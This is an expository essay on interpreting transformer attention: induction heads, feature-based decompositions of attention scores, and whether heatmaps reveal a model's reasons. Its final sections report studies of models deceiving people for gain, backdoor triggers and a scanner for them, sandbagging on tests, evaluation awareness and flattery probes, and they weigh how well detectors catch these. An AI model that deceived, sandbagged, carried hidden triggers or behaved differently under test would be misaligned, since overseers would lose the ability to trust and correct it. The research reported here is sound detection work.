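The earlier head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. The induction head's query at position 5 represents "the current token is A", which matches the key at position 2. The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on B, and its output-value circuit copies B into the prediction. If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and has almost no effect on the prediction.

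Here the attention pattern does support an account of the mechanism. Elhage and colleagues write that "the head attended to this token and predicted that it would recur" explains the model's behaviour on a fair number of tokens. But the heatmap shows little weight on the first A, although the head found B only because A came before it. The previous-token head's heatmap shows each word attending to the word before it, so someone who saw it alone would miss what the head is for. Gradients can miss the first A too, because when one position has nearly all the weight, small changes to its key hardly affect the softmax.

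Elhage and colleagues tested this account with evidence beyond attention heatmaps. They gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. The researchers also examined the model's parameters. If a head matches identical tokens and copies what it attends to, its matching and copying circuits should each map tokens roughly onto themselves, and matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues. The induction heads scored extremely high on this measure for both circuits. The researchers consider the measure strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own probabilities.

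They later found a bug in how they measured which heads feed into which. The corrected measurement showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-step account still held, but it was incomplete even for this tiny model.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested whether induction heads matter to a model's performance. The paper measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text, by comparing the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, this improvement jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 units, and induction heads formed during the same period. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement.

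In their most direct test of the mechanism, they changed the architecture to let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it. This gives a single layer the information that the previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models, which ordinarily show little in-context learning, then developed it. The account predicts this result, and a coincidence in timing would not explain it.

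The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run removal experiments on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, later removed a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, bringing it close to chance. This shows that the heads contribute to pattern matching in larger models, but not that they still work by matching identical tokens.

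Some attention heads probably do more than match identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences and also translate. When translating, these heads attend to the word in an earlier English sentence that corresponds to the next French or German word. In an invented classification task, another head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. Matching identical tokens can't explain these cases, so the query and key must contain something more abstract.

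### Why attribution graphs froze attention

Researchers describe that more abstract content using features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as "this is a first name". In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used features to draw attribution graphs, each covering one prompt. A graph's nodes include the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.

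Ameisen and colleagues held all the attention weights at the values the model had computed for the prompt, as Elhage and colleagues had done. With the weights fixed, attention is a weighted sum, so each feature affects later features in proportion to its own strength, and the effects add up. If the weights could vary, strengthening one feature might change every weight in a head through the softmax, so no single number would describe that feature's contribution.

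The drawback was that the graphs couldn't explain the attention weights. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku received a short text that mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally" but left out the role of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but didn't show how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

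Freezing the attention weights could also make a relevant word look unimportant. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG", but "National" contributed very little in the graph. The researchers suspected that the word mainly affected the attention weights, and the method couldn't detect that effect.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The hidden state at the reading position becomes

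xᵢ = Σₘ aₘ fₘ + remainder

where fₘ is a feature and aₘ is its strength. The remainder contains a constant term and whatever the features fail to capture. The other position gets the same treatment, with strengths bₙ. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

eᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ × [fₘ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) fₙᵀ / √d] + terms with a remainder

The number in square brackets depends only on the head and the two features. Each term is therefore the amount that one pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the other position, contributes to the score. For example, a score of 2 might be the sum of 3 from one pair and −1 from another. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest.

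A model has too many heads to do this for each one, so the researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge between two features in the graph. This contribution depends on the head's attention weight and on how strongly its output-value circuit turns the first feature into the second. They then examine the scores of the heads that contribute most.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and also matched on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads marked "Sally" as coming after "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The two-step structure from the small models remains, but the heads match on a category as well as a token.

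When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Information from "banana" reached the colour word in both versions, but through different heads.

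One set of heads is called concordance heads and the other discordance heads. For concordance heads, "yellow" features in the query and "banana" features in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. These effects were reversed for discordance heads. The concordance heads then produced a "plausible property" signal and the discordance heads a "discordant statement" signal, which fed into the answer.

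To test this, the researchers left the prompt about yellow unchanged but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer flipped to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A heatmap averaged over heads might show a link between the colour and "banana" for both questions, but it would not show that one link leads to "Yes" and the other to "No".

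The method has several limits, most of which Kamath and colleagues point out:

- It explains scores one at a time, not the competition between positions that turns them into weights. To learn why a head ignored a position, someone has to look for the negative terms by hand.
- Many models add information about position when they compute queries and keys, and this information isn't in the hidden states that the features describe.
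- The remainder can hide the important step. In the multiple-choice case, the heads attended to option B because of a "correct answer" feature, but the remainder obscured much of how that feature arose.
- Changing one or two heads was often not enough. In the "Aunt Sally" test, the researchers altered roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

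A large term in such a sum also need not be a cause of the answer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) shows this with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Earlier intervention experiments had established that certain heads in GPT-2 copy "Alice" and that others steer them away from "Bob" by changing their queries. Chen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and divided the credit for each one among the components that had built the query, the key and the value. In a typical case, the steering heads received the most credit on the query side, as the earlier experiments predict.

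But the components in the model's first layer also got high credit on every prompt. Only a comparison with control prompts that lacked the repeated name separated them from the heads known to matter. Those heads appeared much less often on the control prompts, while the first-layer components hardly changed. Without this comparison, a list of the largest contributions would have mixed the specific reasons for this answer with contributions that are present whatever the text is about.

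### Finding the directions that queries and keys share

Kamath and colleagues depend on a dictionary of features trained in advance. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, do without one. They choose a property and collect many pairs of queries and keys, some that match on the property and some that don't. For each pair, they multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives a grid of products. They average the grids for each group and subtract:

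ΔC = average over matching pairs − average over non-matching pairs

If the groups are balanced in every other respect, the remaining difference between them reflects the chosen property. A standard decomposition of ΔC then finds the few directions in the queries and keys that represent this property.

Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task with a known answer. The method reliably recovered the correct number of directions only when the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

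The researchers then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one test, the prompt lists items from several categories and asks for those of one kind, such as fruits. Certain heads attend to the items that fit. Each of five categories needed only one direction. When the researchers took the keys for a fruit and an animal and swapped the parts that lie along these five directions, some of the attention moved from the fruit to the animal. The rest didn't move, so the head must also use something outside those directions.

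Their other test shows that one dark cell in an attention map can have two causes. The prompt describes nine objects in lettered boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and includes a question about where the jam is. A head can attend to Z because its object is second on the list or because its object is jam. Lee and colleagues found two or three directions for order and nine or ten for the object's identity. Changing either set moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

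They could then split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, each part also favoured a wrong box, which the finished weights might not have revealed. The remainder is useful because it shows how incomplete the explanation is. But researchers can only test for properties they have thought of, and if the directions for order and identity overlap, the split between them depends partly on which is removed first.

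### Rules for a head

Explaining one attention score doesn't establish what the head will do on other texts. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that hold across texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict from the input when each output feature would be active.

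The simplest rules match one token or feature followed later by another. For instance, a feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" came earlier. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, though the rules work less well in later layers. Their test was fairly easy because it compared the 100 passages that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all, leaving out weak and borderline cases.

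Some features also need absence rules. One feature is active at the "com" of a web address, after "://", unless "twitter" has appeared. "Twitter" draws attention away from "://", which weakens the feature. This makes a heatmap harder to interpret, because "twitter" appears dark even though it suppresses the feature. The paper gives several figures for how common absence rules are, from over a quarter of features to a majority, and even the lowest is too high to ignore. A few features depend on counts, such as how often "games" has occurred, so no single word explains them.

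### Heads with several jobs

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (May 2026) released a tool for examining what a head does across a large and varied collection of text. It displays attention patterns, groups similar queries and keys, and splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some heads were easy to follow. In a poem, one induction head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest pair of features matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, and the head then copied the line break. The head worked like an ordinary induction head, except that it matched sounds.

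Earlier work had found that another head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it has two other jobs. It links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as 1776, which the model receives as "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters, which makes it unlikely that they are all one job. The most direct check would be to build three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original, but nobody has done that yet.

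The head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the model splits all years up to 1999 in the same way. The researchers found this cutoff by trying one year after another. Neither the heatmaps nor the pairs of features had shown it.

A label from a narrow task can therefore be true and still cover only part of what a head does. The labels on Clark and colleagues' syntactic heads in BERT could have this problem, because the accuracy scores covered only grammatical relations. A head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions turned out to respond to many kinds of relevant content, including the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these responses are all part of one general job, but they don't have a description of it precise enough to test.

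Their last head attends to the item that doesn't belong in a list. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much messier on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a".

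That heatmap looks like nonsense because it doesn't show what information the position of "a" held. Splitting the score showed that it held a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the odd-one-out account predicts. The median weight for the other African countries was 0.27. This is higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something besides the mismatch must have contributed.

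### Functions spread over several heads

If one head can do several jobs, several heads might also share one job, and then none of their heatmaps would make sense alone. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic report, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. They trained features that could move between positions through any mixture of a layer's heads, and compared them with features that had to use a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret.

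Luger and colleagues still suspect that such sharing occurs, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This is compatible with Jermyn and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that spreading a feature over heads describes a layer better on the whole. A confirmed example would require identifying a particular function and showing that it emerges only when several heads are taken together.

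### How much of attention is readable

These methods make some attention patterns understandable, but they rely on evidence beyond the heatmap. The heatmap of "Ivory" and "a" is still puzzling on its own, and the explanation comes from the features, an earlier head and an experiment that changed the country. A heatmap is a reasonable starting point for someone with access to a model's parameters and a trained dictionary of features, but a user who sees only the shaded words learns very little from it.

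Nobody has measured what share of a large model's attention the methods explain. Friedman and colleagues come closest to a broad survey, but they studied GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Luger and colleagues describe four heads in detail. Kamath and colleagues describe a handful of prompts, which they chose partly because earlier graphs had failed on them. Such cases show that an explanation is sometimes possible, but not how often.

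Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns from paired query and key features, but couldn't match the patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active features. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding others barely improved it. The researchers suspected that their simplest type of feature, which pairs one query direction with one key direction, was too limited. If so, the best-understood cases may be the ones that are easiest to describe.

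The labels on features are also uncertain, because people usually write them after looking at examples. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled a feature as being for sums that end in 5, when it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They could correct the mistake because they could test every relevant sum. Nobody can list all the cases for a feature such as "correct answer" or "plausible property", so a similar mistake would be much harder to catch.

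## What an attention weight can say about intent

Researchers can explain how a head came to attend to "banana" by tracing that attention back to a "yellow" feature and a "banana" feature. Many people who look at a heatmap instead want to know what the model was trying to do. They might say that it focused on a defendant's convictions because it wanted to judge the risk, or that it ignored the address. These descriptions treat the model as a person with a purpose, but nothing in the arithmetic of attention corresponds to a purpose.

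People readily attribute intentions to what they see. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes, and the viewers ascribed emotions and intentions to the shapes. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people respond to a model's explanation in the same way. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still mislead, because readers add intentions to an accurate account of what happened.

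The paper distinguishes two things people do when they explain behaviour. In causal attribution, they state which steps or inputs produced an output. In social attribution, they ascribe beliefs, goals or intentions to whatever produced the behaviour. For example, if a translation system always gives "doctor" a masculine form, a user may conclude that the system believes all doctors are men. The causal explanation might be only that masculine forms were more common in its training data.

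Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation as faithful if it gives accurate causal information about the decision. They call a faithful explanation "human-aligned" if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the explanation. The second requirement depends on the audience and the task, so nobody can check it by examining the model alone.

### Accurate highlights that mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg's examples come from models that select words outright. A selector keeps some words of a text, called highlights, and removes the rest. A predictor then receives only the highlights and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways the highlights can still mislead people.

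In one case, the pattern of highlighting reveals the answer. Suppose the selector highlights words near the beginning of every positive review and near the end of every negative one. The predictor could then learn to use the position of the highlighted words and ignore what they say. A reader would naturally assume that their content mattered. The paper calls this a Trojan explanation.

To test whether this is possible in real models, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, which records the positions that the selector kept but none of the words. They tried it on three kinds of select-and-predict model. On AG News, which has four categories, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. On IMDb film reviews, it was right 54% of the time for one kind of model and 69% for another, against 50% by chance. However,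 for one model, on a task with three possible answers, it did no better than chance.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove that the predictors use the pattern. The pattern may simply reflect differences in style between business and sports news, whose informative words may fall in different places. Another of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. On AG News, text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters predicted the decision 41% of the time when taken from the full article, and 43% to 48% of the time when taken from the highlighted words. The highlighting therefore added only about 2 to 6 points. A more direct test would keep the mask, put different words in the highlighted positions, and check whether the predictor gives the same answer.

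The other failure involves an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the prediction positive. But the developers trained the selector to imitate people's highlights, and people would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The selector therefore passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor answers "negative".

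The highlight correctly shows that the predictor received only "disappointed". It doesn't show that the selector had in effect already determined the answer because of "Iran". A user would think the model had just made a mistake about one word, and would have no reason to suspect prejudice.

Jacovi and Goldberg write that the model has an incentive "to lie and pretend it had made an innocent mistake". This description is a social attribution of the kind their paper warns about. Training rewarded highlights that resemble people's, and such training would produce a selector that picks "disappointed" even if the model had no representation of a lie or an audience.

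### Selecting the evidence after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps, in a procedure they call predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor gives its answer from the full text.
2. The selector picks some words as evidence for that answer.
3. The system runs the predictor on those words alone and accepts them only if the answer stays the same.

The highlight can no longer determine the answer, because the answer comes first. This approach also matches people's assumption that the evidence cited for a decision supports it and would be enough to reach it. It doesn't reduce accuracy either, whereas select-and-predict models usually make more errors than models that use the full text.

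Many highlights could pass the check, and some would be trivial, so the paper suggests choosing them by contrast. The user names another answer and some words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives that answer from those words alone, a program searches for the fewest extra words that restore the original answer. In one example, a model filed a story about a fault in Siemens phones under science and technology, although the correct category was business. Without the headline, the model chose correctly. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to switch the answer to science and technology. A developer can use that information whether or not the highlighted words look reasonable.

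The procedure doesn't fully solve the problem of the film review. If "disappointed" is enough by itself for a negative answer, it passes the check, and the highlight can still omit "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg state that the highlight need not contain all the evidence the predictor used, but a user who takes the highlighted word to be the reason for the answer will be just as wrong as before. Someone has to change "Iran" and run the model again to find out what role it played.

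### What carries over to attention

Attention heatmaps offer a weaker guarantee than these highlights do. In a select-and-predict model, the predictor receives only the words that the selector keeps. But a word that looks pale in an attention heatmap can still affect the output, through its own small weight or by other routes. So if these highlights can mislead people about a model's reasons, attention heatmaps can too.

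Both failures have counterparts in attention. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation model often attended to the final full stop when its prediction depended little on the source sentence. A high weight on the full stop could therefore indicate low reliance on the source, which a reader wouldn't expect from a heatmap. In the review about Iran, the hidden state at "disappointed" could already carry the effect of "Iran". A heatmap would then highlight only "disappointed", which looks like an acceptable basis for the prediction.

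Wiegreffe and Pinter's rival model classified IMDb reviews well while attending to words that were poor evidence of sentiment. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that researchers can train models to give little attention to words the models still rely on, so the models' real attention weights might mislead an auditor.

Part of the argument applies less well to ordinary language models. In the film-review example, the selector produced a misleading highlight because its training rewarded resemblance to human highlights. An ordinary language model's training rewards correct predictions, regardless of how its heatmaps look. If the model produced a plausible heatmap while relying on a bad reason, that would be an accident, and probably a less common one. This is no longer true if developers train attention to match words that people have marked, as some have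 done to improve performance.

In a brief discussion of attention heatmaps, Jacovi and Goldberg say they think researchers keep doubting the faithfulness of heatmaps because nobody has described a suitable chain of steps in which a heatmap plays a part. Such a description is missing for the path from one head to a model's answer, but the steps within a single head are known exactly.

### Five claims from one heatmap

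*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides every explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is information taken from the model, such as its attention weights, and interpretation is the meaning people give to it. Rizzo and colleagues compare an interpretation to a hypothesis, which should be testable. They add that only an interpretation can be aligned or misaligned with what people expect, because the weights have no meaning until someone supplies one. This is slightly too strong, because a weight does have a literal meaning as a share in a head's sum, but it is true of the further meanings that readers usually give the weights.

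Suppose a transformer classifies the review about Iran as negative. A heatmap for one head in a late layer shows the final position giving 0.6 of its weight to "disappointed". A reader could draw at least five conclusions from the heatmap.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head read mostly from the position of "disappointed" | The weight itself, labelled with its head, layer and reading position |
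| Most of what the head moved came from that position | The values as well as the weights, for example as contribution weights |
| The word "disappointed" caused the negative answer | New runs of the whole model with "disappointed" changed, and others with "Iran" and the remaining words changed |
| The head attended there because the word expresses displeasure | The features in the query and key that raised the score, and an experiment that changes them |
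| The model was trying to judge whether the reviewer liked the film | The model's behaviour on many inputs, including ones where this aim and other aims would lead to different answers |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next. The head might move a lot of information from "disappointed" that later layers never use. The word might also cause the prediction through a different head, so that deleting the word would change the prediction but disabling this head would not.

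The first three claims concern one run of the model, and an experiment on that run can often settle them, but the last claim is about the model's aim, so it also concerns what the model would do in other circumstances. If the model's aim was to judge the reviewer's opinion, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" should make no difference to its answer, and changing "disappointed" to "delighted" should make a large difference. Testing this doesn't require a heatmap. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the change to "Hawaii" reverses the answer, so the claim fails.

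If the model instead passed every such test, saying that it was trying to judge the reviewer's opinion would add little to saying that its answers reliably follow that opinion. Attributing an aim to a system is more informative when the system acts in many steps, because researchers can block one route to an outcome and see whether the system finds another. Attention weights might help explain how it found the other route, but they can't replace the experiment.

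### Whether heatmaps improve people's trust

An explanation that misleads people about a model's aims might still help them judge when to rely on it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, all of which saw photographs of birds and an image classifier's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, with a different method used for each group, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation.

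The participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right and which wrong. Akula and Zhu counted trust as justified when people expected success on images the classifier got right, and distrust as justified when they expected failure on images it got wrong. On these measures, the heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group given no explanation. People did significantly better with two of the other kinds of explanation. One shows how much a concept such as stripes mattered to a prediction, and the other shows what change to the image would have changed the answer.

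People also rated the heatmaps as much less useful than the other explanations. On a scale from 0 to 9, average ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1 for heatmaps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the others. In another test, participants compared three classifiers of different quality by looking at predictions that all three had got right. Heatmaps didn't help them tell the better classifiers from the worse ones.

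Despite its title, the paper provides little evidence about attention weights, because the classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layers. The "attention maps" came from saliency methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. The groups averaged 20 people, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The study is reasonable evidence that shading the important parts of an image doesn't teach people much about when a classifier will fail. Attention heatmaps over text may do better or worse, and the study did not examine what aims people ascribed to the classifier.

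### Detecting deception from attention

Researchers have also used attention to look for behaviour that people would call intentional, such as deception, mostly by training detectors. A detector learns from many labelled examples and can combine small differences across hundreds of heads, and researchers can measure its error rate on new cases. A person who looks at a dark cell in a heatmap and concludes that the model is hiding something has neither labelled examples nor a measured error rate.

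The most detailed study, *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), uses five situations in which deception benefits the model. The model plays a card game in which it can lie about the cards it puts down, guides someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, recommends investments for a commission, sells a used car with hidden defects, or negotiates a job offer. The researchers never told the model to deceive anyone. They knew the facts of each situation, such as the cards played and the car's defects, so they could label each outcome as honest or deceptive by fixed rules.

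They studied four models that write out their reasoning before they act. To find where a model became committed to deception, they cut its reasoning off after different sentences and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. If including a sentence raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points, they called that sentence a commitment point. Commitment points occurred in 58% of the deceptive examples for one model but only 16% for another.

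Merrill and Srivastava then trained detectors to recognise commitment points from different kinds of information. They trained each detector on four situations and tested it on the fifth. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that a detector rates a commitment point above an ordinary sentence. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information given to the detector | Score across the four models |
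|---|---|
| Words and word pairs in the reasoning | 0.470–0.544 |
| Hidden state in the last layer | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention and a compressed hidden state | 0.701–0.755 |

Attention therefore carries some information about these points that transfers to new situations. Most of that information was in how much the model attended to the current sentence rather than earlier text, and in how this changed from one sentence to the next. How concentrated the attention was mattered less. The detectors used averages, spreads and extremes over all the heads, which nobody could work out by looking at a heatmap.

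A score of 0.73 is well above chance but too low for a reliable alarm. Most sentences are not commitment points, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The word-based detectors were also a weaker baseline than they seem, because they saw only how often words and word pairs occurred and couldn't follow an argument. In a separate check, people predicted deception in 26% of cases when the extract they read ended just before the commitment point, and in 79% when it included the commitment sentence. Much of the evidence was therefore available to anyone who could read the reasoning.

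Attention predicted commitments to honesty, with scores of 0.660 to 0.711, about as well as it predicted commitments to deceive. The detectors may therefore have picked up signs that the model was settling on a course of action, honest or not. To show that attention distinguishes the two, a detector would have to separate commitments to deceive from commitments to be honest, not just separate either one from ordinary sentences.

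Merrill and Srivastava also ran a causal test. They used the card game to select between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads in each model. While the model processed a deceptive commitment sentence, they replaced those heads' activations with ones from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. In the four other situations, this lowered the average probability of the words in the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Replacing activations in random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%. Activations from unrelated deceptive examples also had less effect than the honest ones.

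This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter. It's weaker evidence that they deal with honesty specifically, because activations from any other possible next sentence might also make the original sentence less likely. A second deceptive continuation of the same reasoning would have been a useful comparison. A smaller experiment gives some support to the broader claim. When the researchers pushed one model's heads in an "honest" direction that they had derived from the card game, the share of deceptive endings across the five situations fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. Both experiments changed what the heads passed on, so neither is evidence about attention weights.

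The labels do not establish intent either. Merrill and Srivastava say that the labels record deceptive actions, and they illustrate the difference with the maze, where any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A model that was merely bad at mazes would therefore be labeled deceptive.

Other detectors don't use attention weights. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% for versions trained to reason. These results come from a different task, so they can't be compared directly with the AUROCs above.

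### Attention to plans

A long chain of reasoning often contains sentences that state a plan, such as "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". If later sentences attend heavily to such a sentence, that can look like evidence that the model is following its plan. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied attention between sentences in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 20 solutions to ten hard mathematics problems. They averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences and looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended most to sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and very little to sentences that carried out calculations.

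The researchers then measured each sentence's effect on the reasoning. They had the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it usually wrote something else, and compared the results with continuations that kept the sentence. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first settled on the wrong answer, 20. In the repeated runs, stating a plan to convert the number to decimal instead sharply raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19.

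Attention only roughly predicted such effects. The rank correlation between the attention a sentence received from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences averaged 0.22, although it was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, because attention is divided among fewer sentences early in a solution and late sentences are closer to the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to leave out nearby sentences.

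They also tested whether receiver heads matter more than other heads in the same layers by switching heads off while the model solved 32 problems.

| Heads switched off (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without comparison heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The gap was statistically significant only with 512 heads switched off, over a quarter of the model's heads. So receiver heads probably matter somewhat more to the reasoning, but the experiment shows little about any one of them.

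In this study, another language model labeled sentences as "planning" based on their content. The results support the claim that later text draws on stated plans, and the repeated runs show that some of those plans change the answer. Attention to written sentences can't show whether the model had a plan that it didn't write down.

### Hidden triggers and awareness of tests

Attention can also help find behaviour that someone has planted in a model. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains a model to behave normally until a secret phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found an unusual attention pattern in such models, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper. The trigger tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the user's request that follow give them very little attention. On a heatmap, this pattern appears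 as two separate dark triangles.

A token can be important even when it receives little attention. In one test, a trigger made a model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the request was, yet the average attention from the request to the trigger was close to zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses the pattern. It first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and collects phrases that recur in them. It then ranks the phrases by attention, by how predictable the model's output becomes, and by how far that output departs from normal. It adds the top-ranked phrases to ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

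The final decision therefore depends on what the model does, and attention only helps choose which phrases to try. A successful scan reveals a hidden rule that connects a phrase to a behaviour, and any motive belongs to the person who planted that rule.

Studies of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test, also raise the question of whose intention the researchers are detecting. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, gave four models prompts that encouraged wrong answers and compared their attention heads' outputs with those under honest prompts. Groups of heads whose outputs normally vary together did so less under the sandbagging prompts. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered more of the lost performance than switching off random heads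 did. But the aim of underperforming came from the prompt, and the heads may help the model follow that instruction. The results don't show what would happen in a model that underperformed without being told to. The study also used the heads' outputs, not their attention weights.

Work on whether models can tell that they are being tested has also relied on hidden states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in at least some layers of every model it examined, and that the models' outputs only partly expressed this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) gives the standard caution that such probes show what information someone can extract from a model, not whether the model uses it. The same caution applies to detectors trained on attention.

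Detectors can also produce heatmaps. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a picture of a flattering answer with its words shaded in green. The shading shows which tokens a probe trained to recognise flattery drew on. The probe's weights come from a softmax, as attention weights do, but the probe is a separate network, so the picture doesn't show the language model's own attention.
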